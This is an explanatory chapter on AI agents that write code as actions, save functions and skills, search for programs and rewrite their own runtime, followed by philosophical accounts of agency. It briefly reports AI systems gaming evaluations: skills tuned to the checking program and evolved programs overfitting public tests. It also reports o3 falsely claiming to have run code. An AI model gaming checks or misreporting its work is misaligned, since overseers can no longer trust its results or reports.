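Suppose the shop has 40 suppliers and the manager asks which ones made late deliveries in September. The model has a tool that returns one supplier's delivery records. With JSON calls, the model generates 40 calls and the runtime adds 40 results to the context. At 500 tokens each, the results take up 20,000 tokens, but only a few dates in them matter.

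If the runtime offers the same tool as a Python function, the model can generate one short program instead:

```python
for s in suppliers:
    for d in get_deliveries(s, month="2026-09"):
        if d["arrived"] > d["due"]:
            print(s, d["due"], d["arrived"])
```

Each time the program calls `get_deliveries`, the runtime runs the real tool and returns the result to the program. Only the lines that the program prints enter the model's context.

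In CodeAct, which Xingyao Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes each action as Python code and receives the output or error message before writing the next. On tasks that needed several tools, CodeAct raised success rates by up to about 20 percentage points compared with calls in JSON or plain text.

Companies have since built the idea into their products. Hugging Face's agent library lets models write their actions as Python. In November 2025 Anthropic introduced "programmatic tool calling", in which Claude writes a program that calls the developer's tools from a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. Anthropic also described a way to present MCP tools as files of code. The model then opens only the definitions it needs, so hundreds of tool descriptions no longer have to fit into the context.

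The drawback of this saving is that the model never processes the intermediate results. If a parcel got lost, for example, its record might have an empty string where the arrival date should be. Python treats an empty string as smaller than any date string, so the program wouldn't print the lost parcel, even though it was the worst delivery of the month. With separate calls, the model would have had that record in its context and might have mentioned it.

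Permissions also need more care. If the loop called a refund tool, approval to run the program shouldn't count as approval for 40 refunds, so the runtime has to check each call the program makes.

### Functions saved for reuse

The manager will probably ask about late deliveries again in October, so it makes sense to keep the program. In an early experiment, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, had an expensive model write functions for a cheap one to use:

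1. GPT-4 received three solved examples of a task and wrote a general Python function for it. If the function crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
2. GPT-4 turned three more examples into calls to the function, each with a check that the result matched the known answer.
3. GPT-4 combined the function and these three worked calls into one text.
4. For every new problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo received this text and wrote a call, which the interpreter executed.

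The second step was a limited test because GPT-4 could correct the call but not the function when a check failed. In 60 attempts, the error messages helped it repair a mistake only twice. However, the expected answers came from the dataset rather than from GPT-4.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six tasks, each with 240 test problems. "Text" means the model answered without the function, reasoning in text first on the ordering and sorting tasks but answering directly on the meeting task.

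| Task | GPT-3.5, text | GPT-3.5, function | GPT-4, text | GPT-4, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the order of five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 18.9 | 100 | 55.6 | 100 |

For the first task, GPT-4's function tries all 120 orders and returns one that satisfies every condition. Both models used the same function, so the gap between 79.7% and 86.6% must come from how they translated sentences such as "the gray book is to the right of the orange book" into arguments.

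One call to GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much as one to GPT-3.5. If a GPT-3.5 call costs c and GPT-4 writes the function in three calls, then solving n problems costs about nc + 45c when GPT-3.5 uses the function with one call per problem, and 15nc with GPT-4 alone. Using the function is cheaper for four or more problems, as long as all the calls are about equally long. For 240 problems, the costs are about 285c and 3,600c.

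Writing the function was harder than using it. GPT-3.5 failed in all five attempts to write one for the ordering task, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had been given. GPT-4 succeeded in three of five.

Voyager, another system from 2023, built a library of programs while playing Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote a program for a task such as crafting a pickaxe, and the runtime ran it in the game and returned any errors along with the state of the game. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the program had completed the task. If it had, the runtime saved it in the library, indexed by a vector representing its description. For each new task, a retriever found the five closest programs, and new programs could call saved ones.

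The Voyager paper also reports tests of the system with parts removed. Without the library, progress levelled off in the later stages of the game, when new tasks could have built on earlier programs. Without the judging step, the system discovered 73% fewer kinds of items, which suggests that a library helps only if something keeps bad programs out of it.

### A function that passes its tests

Although a learned model writes the function, the saved function is an explicit program. It is deterministic unless it draws random numbers, calls a model or reads data that change. A developer can read it, test it and correct a single line, which isn't possible when a model works out each answer afresh.

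The function's mistakes are just as permanent. Here is a shortened version of the function that GPT-4 wrote for finding a meeting time, with hours as plain numbers, so that 13.5 means half past one:

```python
def find_slot(a, b, length):
    for a_start, a_end in a:
        for b_start, b_end in b:
            start = max(a_start, b_start)
            end = min(a_end, b_end)
            if end - start >= length:
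                return start
    return None
```

The function takes two people's free periods and looks for an overlap that is long enough. Suppose a developer tries it on three one-hour meetings, saves it, and later connects it to the staff calendar:

| Case | Person A is free | Person B is free | Correct start | Function's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 9–11 | 10–12 | 10 | 10 |
| Test 2 | 9–10, 13–15 | 14–16 | 14 | 14 |
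| Test 3 | 9–10 | 11–12 | None | None |
| New case | 13–13.5, 13.5–14 | 13–14 | 13 | None |

In the new case, the calendar lists free time in half-hour blocks. Both people are free from one to two o'clock, but the function compares single blocks of A's with single blocks of B's, so it finds no overlap longer than half an hour and reports that no time works. Because that is a valid answer to some requests, the runtime gets no error message, and the same failure will recur whenever a meeting has to span two blocks. A developer who notices can correct the function for all future requests by making it merge adjacent blocks before comparing them.

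Cai and colleagues found that GPT-4's function answered all 240 test problems correctly. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the problems all came from one template, which presumably listed each free period as a single block.

Tests that the model writes itself can be less informative than tests written by someone else, because they may contain the same misunderstanding as the function. Suppose a model writes 100 functions, misreads the task in 10 of them, and saves the functions that pass their tests. If someone else's tests catch nine of the 10, one wrong function is saved. If the model writes the tests and repeats its misreading in eight of the 10 cases, at least eight wrong functions are saved.

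### How well current models write tools

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models design tools from scratch, using 86 working MCP servers with 508 tools. A model gets only a description of what a server should do, and has to decide which tools are needed, define their arguments and write the code. The researchers then run tests the model hasn't seen, taken mostly from recorded calls to the original tools. The strict tests include invalid and extreme inputs. Finally, a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, attempts a set of tasks with the new tools, and a language model judges the results.

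Each model wrote the tools either in a single attempt or in a loop of up to ten steps, in which it could run its code and make repairs. The table shows both results as percentages, with the single attempt first:

| Model | Servers that ran | Tools that passed the strict tests | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9 → 94.1 | 16.1 → 24.6 | 37.2 → 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 → 97.7 | 3.7 → 25.5 | 10.3 → 58.1 |
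| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 → 97.1 | 10.8 → 21.2 | 28.7 → 47.2 |

The loop got nearly all the servers running, but about three quarters of the tools still failed the strict tests. This would be expected if repairs depend on error messages, since a wrong result, unlike a crash, usually doesn't produce one. Many tasks succeeded anyway, probably because ordinary requests seldom involve the inputs that break a tool, just as most calendars wouldn't break the meeting function.

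Models newer than these three may write better tools. The task scores also depend partly on Qwen3-14B, which can fail even with good tools, so Xia and colleagues ran it with the original tools for comparison.

### Whether self-written skills help

Many systems now save skills instead of single functions. A skill is a folder with written instructions for a type of task and, often, scripts to run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, with a fixed program to check each result. In one condition, a model first wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with those skills. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed:

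| Runtime and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Skills based on human expertise helped a great deal, but models did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. *SoK* reports a drop of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

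The researchers looked for reasons for the drop in 12 transcripts, most of them from tasks where the conditions differed sharply. In ten, the model never opened or mentioned the skills. This can't explain the drop, because an unused skill should leave the score unchanged. Missing runs could account for one to three points at most. In Claude Code, the model sometimes used up the attempt writing the skills before it had produced a solution.

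One transcript shows a saved error at work. The task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The self-written skill claimed that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and its script included a conversion by a factor of 1,000. Both attempts ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, although every other step was right. The curated skill warned against exactly this assumption. (Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task itself may have been ambiguous.)

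The clearest success was equally doubtful. In a task about repairing a web page, the skill that the model wrote for itself named the faulty components and listed every element the checking program would examine. It gave the answers to that one task and would have been little use for repairing another page.

*SkillsBench* has the model write skills before it has any experience of the task. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests models on investment tasks, similarly gave the model 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem, and the self-written skills usually didn't help. Skills may still become useful when a system keeps and corrects them over many tasks, as Voyager did.

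*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a system that manages its skills in this way and reports 85.2% accuracy with skills the system created. The figure covers only the 47 tasks for which the system produced skills, and these may have been easier than the rest. One of its most successful skills included the file format that the checking program required, so some of the gain may come from knowing how the output would be checked.

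### Programs found by search

A person can also write the test and leave a model to generate candidates until one scores well. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, works like this. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem and a first program, typically a naive one. The user normally supplies an evaluator as well, a program that gives each candidate a score. The system then repeats three steps:

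1. Software selects some of the better programs found so far.
2. Language models generate modified versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, only correct programs with top scores join the collection.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. Mathematics suits the system because a program can check exactly whether the product is right and count the multiplications.

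Few evaluators are that complete. If the shop used such a search to plan deliveries and the evaluator measured only the route's length, the highest-scoring program would leave out the most distant customers. The evaluator would also have to check that every parcel arrives. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints of this kind. The specification therefore took considerable human work, even though the model wrote the programs.

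Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how far an evaluator's score can mislead. They recorded 121 runs of four openly available systems that work similarly to AlphaEvolve. For the programming contest problems, they rescored the programs that had done best on the public tests, using the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs had adapted to the public tests in ways that didn't carry over to the private ones. On one problem, one system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests although its public score had risen, while another system gained 1,606.

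In these runs, the models also invented less than one would expect from the scores. They most often edited numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. AlphaEvolve was not among the systems studied, so its figures may differ.

### Systems that rewrite their own runtime

AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve an outside problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that applies a similar search to the code around the model. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system relies on tests.

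It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and adds to it in cycles:

1. Software picks an agent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants have the best chance, but none has a chance of zero.
2. The model examines a log of that agent's failures and proposes a new feature.
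3. The agent implements the feature in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to 50 more, and the very best agents attempt 200 in total.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% after 80 cycles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. This agent could view part of a file and replace a single passage without rewriting everything. It also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose among them. The code for this procedure is explicit, but a learned model makes the choice, so a reader can't predict from the code which attempt it will choose.

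The 50% score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same tasks to select the best agent and to report its score. Their transfer tests are more convincing. When they replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of 200 tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The improved agent also solved 28.9% of a different set of programming tasks that were not used in the search, compared with 14.2% for the original. The weights never changed, so the gains came from the rewritten code.

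In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed in advance the model, the benchmark tasks, and the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive. Each agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit, and a fixed procedure designed for coding produced the instruction for each change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable, so the system can also rewrite the code that proposes and makes changes. The new system's accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71%, though it started at 0 only because the first agent's answers weren't in the required format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. A version that researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, but the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. Making the improvement procedure editable therefore seems to have removed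 the need to adapt it by hand, but it did not clearly produce better results.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem, without needing a new generation of agents.

In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the system still could not edit the model's weights, the tasks, the scoring or the choice of parents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating self-improvement.

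## What it takes to be an agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrite much of their own code, but people choose their tasks and scoring. Whether they still count as agents depends on what an agent is, and the main accounts disagree even about much simpler systems. Four simple systems make good test cases: a pocket calculator, a thermostat that switches on the shop's heating when the room gets cold, a chess engine, and a language model without tools, like the first of the shop's four systems.

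### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to predict its behaviour from its material and the laws of nature. The design stance is to assume that it will work as its designer intended. The intentional stance is to work out which goals and beliefs it ought to have in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess engine can't follow its millions of calculations but can predict that it will take an undefended queen. On Dennett's account, a system has goals and beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance, even if no particular part inside it is the goal or the belief.

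The intentional stance seems to make everything an agent, since we could say that a rock "wants" to reach the bottom of a hill. Dennett answers that attributing wants to the rock doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from gravity. Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a vast database, is a more serious problem. We could use the intentional stance to predict its conversation as well as a person's, even though it only retrieves stored text. A defender can reply that no machine of that size could exist, so anything real that is this predictable must work in some other way. But that reply treats behaviour as evidence about the inner workings, which suggests that the inner workings matter.

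### Davidson and Anscombe on intentional action

Donald Davidson's account has a condition about how behaviour comes about. It is the best-known version of the standard theory, which explains actions by wants and beliefs. According to a paper he published in 1963, a person does something for a reason if:

1. she favours actions of a certain kind;
2. she believes that what she is doing is of that kind;
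3. this attitude and this belief cause her to do it.

Davidson later added that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. A shop manager who hits 8 instead of 5 on her calculator has still acted, because she meant to press a key, though not to enter the wrong figure.

Davidson himself found the main difficulty with the third condition. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it, and this thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson concluded that a want and belief have to cause an action in the right way, and he doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

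Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional action by a question rather than a cause. An action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason. The question doesn't apply if the person wasn't aware of doing it, or noticed it only by observing herself. On this view, people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves. Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may doubt that the tenth is coming through, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

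Both accounts take adult humans as their model. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) objects that conditions drawn from human agency can't describe agents in general, because they exclude most animals as well as machines.

### Systems that maintain themselves

A bacterium has no beliefs in Davidson's sense, but biologists find it natural to describe it as doing things. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, wanted to replace this loose or metaphorical talk with a definition that could guide research on living things and on artificial agents. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, restate the three conditions and apply them to language models:

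- **Individuality:** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its environment.
- **Normativity:** This process sets norms for the system, because some conditions help it to continue and others threaten it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** The system regulates its exchanges with the environment according to those norms, so it is the source of what it does.

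A bacterium's metabolism produces its parts and the membrane around them. That makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. When it swims towards more sugar, it changes its own situation in line with those norms. A hospital patient also benefits when a nurse turns them over, but the nurse causes the movement, so the patient hasn't acted.

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that the norms can come from habits as well as from metabolism, because a network of habits can also sustain itself. A person keeps up an identity, such as being a philosopher, by acting on it. This helps explain why the shop manager would surely still have a reason to go through the accounts even if she could never die or fall ill. Nothing she did would be necessary for her survival, but her habits and identity would still need upkeep. However, if a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is enough to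 create norms, it is less clear why a program could never have such a pattern.

### Adapting to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that applies to a system whatever it is made of. An agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects on the world. A shop that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

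Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The lower row of the causal diagram describes a single run, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. The upper row contains the mechanism behind each of these variables, with an arrow down to the variable it governs: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese.

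What makes the mouse an agent is a further pair of arrows in the upper row, from the ice and from the cheese placement to the decision rule. They mean that the rule would change if either of these changed and the mouse had a chance to learn about it, for example over many trials. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and if it chooses left, the chance is 1 minus that.

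| p | q | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

Kenton and colleagues add two controls. In the first, the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, so an agent should stop responding to where the cheese is. In the second, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

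The result depends on whether the process that created a system counts as part of it. Suppose someone replaces the shop's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy no longer adapts after training.

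One might object that this puts the agency in the wrong place, because the designers are already agents and we learn little about the thermostat by including them. Kenton and colleagues regard this dependence on the designers as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This view is reasonable for predicting what a training process will produce, but it is less helpful to someone who has only the finished system and wants to know whether it pursues anything.

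### Why Butlin separates two kinds of learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reaches the opposite conclusion about trained systems. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, in which behaviour is action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. A bird's learned pecking at red pellets meets this condition. So does the classifying done by AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, but Butlin thinks that AlexNet pursues no goal.

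AlexNet used supervised learning. For every training image, it produced an output, received the correct label and adjusted its weights. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, which doesn't specify the right output, and the system's output affects its next input. A system that learns this way can find out that an action is worth taking for what it makes possible later, which Butlin calls its instrumental value.

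Suppose a program is learning a game in which it can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door. The door earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10 points, where the game also ends. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program keeps an estimate Q of the total reward to expect from each action in each state. After every action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

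where R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let each estimate move the whole way at once. The first time the program opens the chest, the formula gives 10 + 0 − 0, so opening the chest has an estimate of 10. The next time it opens the door, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. From then on, the program prefers the door to the coin, although the door itself has never earned a point. AlexNet could not learn anything similar, because its next training image was the same whether or not it had recognised the panda in the last one.

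Butlin's conditions follow from this difference. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. a process that involves learning has led it to give certain outputs for certain inputs;
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it serves to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes.

A system that has stopped learning can still meet these conditions, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. Butlin would not count a network as an agent if it had learned to copy the game program's every move by supervised learning, because the fact that the door leads to the chest played no part in its training.

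Dennett had already asked Dretske why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin largely grants Dretske the point without fully defending it. He also accepts the verdict that many people find hardest to believe, that "swampman", an exact copy of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it would have no history. Swampman would still talk and behave like anyone else. Butlin looks at history because present behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a system that pursues something from one that copies such a system.

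### Dung's five dimensions

Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that no single condition can do all the work people expect of the concept. He describes five dimensions, and a system can score high on some and low on others:

- **Goal-directedness:** At the minimum, the system seeks certain states from many starting points and keeps to them despite disturbances, so that attributing goals to it helps to predict it. At a higher level, it represents how valuable different outcomes are and works out which action will bring about the best one.
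- **Autonomy:** The system becomes active without somebody starting it. It scores higher if its behaviour comes more from learning and less from its design.
- **Efficacy:** The system's behaviour affects the world without another being carrying out the action. An effect on a virtual world, or under human supervision, counts for less.
- **Planning:** The system has learned to value some outcomes for what they make possible later. It scores higher the further ahead it can plan.
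- **Intentionality:** The system acts for reasons. For Dung, it is enough that it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

Goal-directedness comes first because the other four dimensions of agency count only in a system that has some degree of it. One system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, there may be no overall ranking.

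Dung's list is open to question. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) also treats agency as a profile, but it uses seven capacities, including representation, expectation and decision-making, and leaves out efficacy. Dung defends his selection as useful, so other lists could suit other purposes. A deeper problem is that his account still needs a threshold, since a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all. He takes that threshold from Dennett, so Blockhead would presumably pass it.

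### Verdicts on the four cases

The table shows whether each of the four systems counts as an agent under each account. For Kenton and colleagues' account, the entries are for each system without its makers. All four systems would count as agents if their makers were included.

| Account | Calculator | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language model without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
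| Davidson | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Anscombe | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | No | Depends on the engine | Disputed |
| Butlin | No | No | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |
| Dung | No | Minimal | Minimal or more | Minimal, but disputed |

A calculator meets none of the criteria for agency. As Dung points out, saying that it has the goal of calculating correctly doesn't help predict what it will display, because there is no state that it consistently works toward. A thermostat does have such a state, since it brings the room back to the same temperature whether someone has opened a window or the sun has come out. This seems to be enough for minimal goal-directedness. Dennett was willing to treat the thermostat as the simplest case in which talk of beliefs and goals applies, although it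 is so simple that we can predict its behavior just as well from the design stance.

A traditional chess engine searches ahead using rules and a position-scoring formula written by programmers. Butlin doesn't count this as agency, because the engine has learned nothing. AlphaZero, which Chai and Railton discuss, learned by playing against itself, so it passes Butlin's test. Kenton's test, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences, can reverse these verdicts. Suppose the rules change so that the player who loses the queen first wins. An AlphaZero with frozen weights would go on protecting its queen. A traditional engine would too, unless it read the rules and scoring formula from a file, in which case it would adapt as soon as someone edited the file.

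Whether a chess engine could meet Davidson's criterion for agency depends on what counts as a belief. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that learning systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of a move, given their goals. Dung replies that this is only the higher level of goal-directedness, and that the reasons must be the system's own, which may require the ability to reflect on them.

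The accounts disagree about language models more than about any other case. Dung says a language model has the goal of predicting text accurately. This is hard to reconcile with his verdict on the calculator, since a model that computes the probabilities for one token doesn't keep any state steady against disturbances either. A better argument that language models are minimally goal-directed would be that, after posttraining, they often steer a conversation back to the user's request.

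For Davidson, whether a model is an agent depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. Millière and Buckner report two reasons to doubt that it does. A model's answers often change with the wording of the prompt, which is odd if they express a stable belief. Researchers have also trained programs to detect from a network's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true, and some of these programs did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on. Millière and Buckner also discuss an argument that models do have beliefs and intentions, because people constantly and correctly say that models answer questions, and answering a question requires both. This argument seems weak, because a sceptic can agree that models answer questions but deny that "answer" means the same thing for a machine.

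A model can answer Anscombe's question "Why?", but its answers don't reliably match what it is doing. When o3 claimed to have run a Python program that never ran, it lacked the kind of self-knowledge that Anscombe had in mind. People also misreport their reasons, but they seldom believe that they are using a computer when they aren't.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that a language model clearly fails individuality and normativity and partly fails asymmetry. It fails individuality because its activity doesn't produce it or keep it running. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, since the weights, the text passing through them and the hardware are all candidates. It fails normativity because engineers chose the error measure that shaped its weights, and it partly fails asymmetry because the user's prompt starts each interaction. Barandiaran and Almendros also claim that a model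 never detects a mistake unless someone prompts it to. Models that reason at length in text now often correct themselves, which weakens this part of the case. But their standard for correction still comes from training, so they still fail normativity on this account.

Kenton and colleagues' remark about frozen policies suggests that a language model fails their test, but a model can also respond to information in its prompt. Suppose the prompt includes a note that the reader's screen shows only the first line of any reply. A current model will probably put its answer first, which looks like adapting to a change in what its output achieves. The model's weights are the same as before, and the note is just another input. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because they can be told about such a change in words. One of their controls would help to show whether the model is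 adapting, which is to add a note that nobody will read the reply. The size of the screen then no longer matters, so a model that still puts its answer first is probably following a pattern from its training.

Whether Butlin counts a language model as an agent depends on how it was trained. In pretraining, the model's prediction doesn't affect which text comes next, so the model can't learn to choose a token for what that token makes possible. Butlin therefore denies that models with only this training are agents, even though their outputs become their inputs when people use them. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose tokens this way. In the ReTool experiments, one version of the model learned to solve maths problems by reasoning in text alone, with a reward only for the final answer. Each token became part of the input for the next, and training favoured early steps that led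 to correct answers later. This version seems to meet both conditions without using any tool.

### Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

Several of these verdicts depended on what was included, such as the thermostat's designers. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable. It divides the 2009 definition into four conditions and argues that each requires a choice that facts about the system don't settle. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

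1. **Individuality** requires a boundary. The boundary around a person with a stick could include the stick or leave it out. For a learning program with a neural network, it could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and this can change which policy is optimal.
2. **Source of action** requires a choice of causal variables. Kenton and colleagues say so themselves. If the diagram of the mouse leaves out its choice, their procedure labels its position as the decision.
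3. **Normativity** requires a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of outputting 20°. Any behaviour at all is optimal for a system to which every outcome is worth zero.
4. **Adaptivity** requires a decision about which changes count. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts in one sense. In another it doesn't, because its rule stays the same.

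Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. The argument establishes that a claim such as "the thermostat is an agent" is incomplete unless these choices are specified, but it doesn't show that all choices are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but when we check whether a driver broke the speed limit, the relevant frame is the road.

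A stated purpose can also determine where to draw the boundary when judging agency. A shop owner who wants to know whether her thermostat will cope with the new cooler should draw it around the device, and the answer is no. If a researcher wants to know whether the manufacturer's next thermostat will work with coolers, the boundary should include the designers, and the answer is yes. These answers don't conflict, and either could turn out to be false. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle, which would rule out saying that a rock wants to roll downhill.

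Their argument about individuality also changes the condition. They require a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings, while Barandiaran and Almendros require the system to produce or sustain that boundary itself. An observer can choose to count the stick as part of the person, but the person's metabolism still maintains the hand and not the stick. Someone could reject self-production as a condition of agency, but that would be a dispute about the definition.

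A stated purpose is least helpful for assessing normativity. Suppose one researcher describes a language model as trying to help the user, and another describes it as trying to produce text that human raters would like. In everyday use, the two descriptions predict nearly the same replies, so predictive power gives no reason to prefer either. Their predictions differ in unusual cases, such as when a helpful answer would annoy the raters. Until someone tests such cases, a claim about which goal the model has goes beyond the evidence.

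### Determinism and chance

None of the accounts above requires a system to be unpredictable or random. Still, many people feel that a deterministic machine can't really act, because it could not have done anything else. Philosophers have long debated the same worry about humans. In that debate, determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Compatibilists believe that action, or free will, is possible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this.

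Compatibilists care about how behaviour comes about. The manager picks up the calculator because she wants a figure, and if she had wanted a coffee, she would have gone to the kitchen. Her behaviour depends on her reasons whether or not physics is deterministic. Kenton's test has the same structure, since it is about what a system would do if its actions had different consequences. A deterministic program can pass, because the formal version treats a decision rule as a deterministic function of the available information and a noise term, and the test works just as well if the noise term has no effect. For example, with the original probabilities, the mouse's best rule is always to choose right, which requires no noise.

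The best-known argument on the other side is Peter van Inwagen's. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together imply that the manager picks up the calculator today. She has no say over the distant past or the laws, so she has no say over what they imply, including her picking up the calculator. Compatibilists usually reject the last step. In one sense, she has no say over something if it would have happened whatever she wanted. The distant past would have been the same whatever she wanted, but the calculator would have stayed on the desk if she hadn't wanted to pick it up. Incompatibilists answer that the same problem arises for her wants, because the past and the laws fixed those too.

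Most incompatibilists argue that determinism rules out free will or moral responsibility, so one could accept their argument and still hold that a deterministic system acts. Helen Steward argues that determinism rules out agency itself. On her view, an agent, in acting, settles what will happen, but in a deterministic world that was settled long ago. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* similarly describes the philosophical idea of an agent as a system for which things can be up to it. If "up to it" means that the past leaves the matter open, no deterministic system is an agent. If the world is deterministic, that includes humans, so this requirement wouldn't distinguish people from machines.

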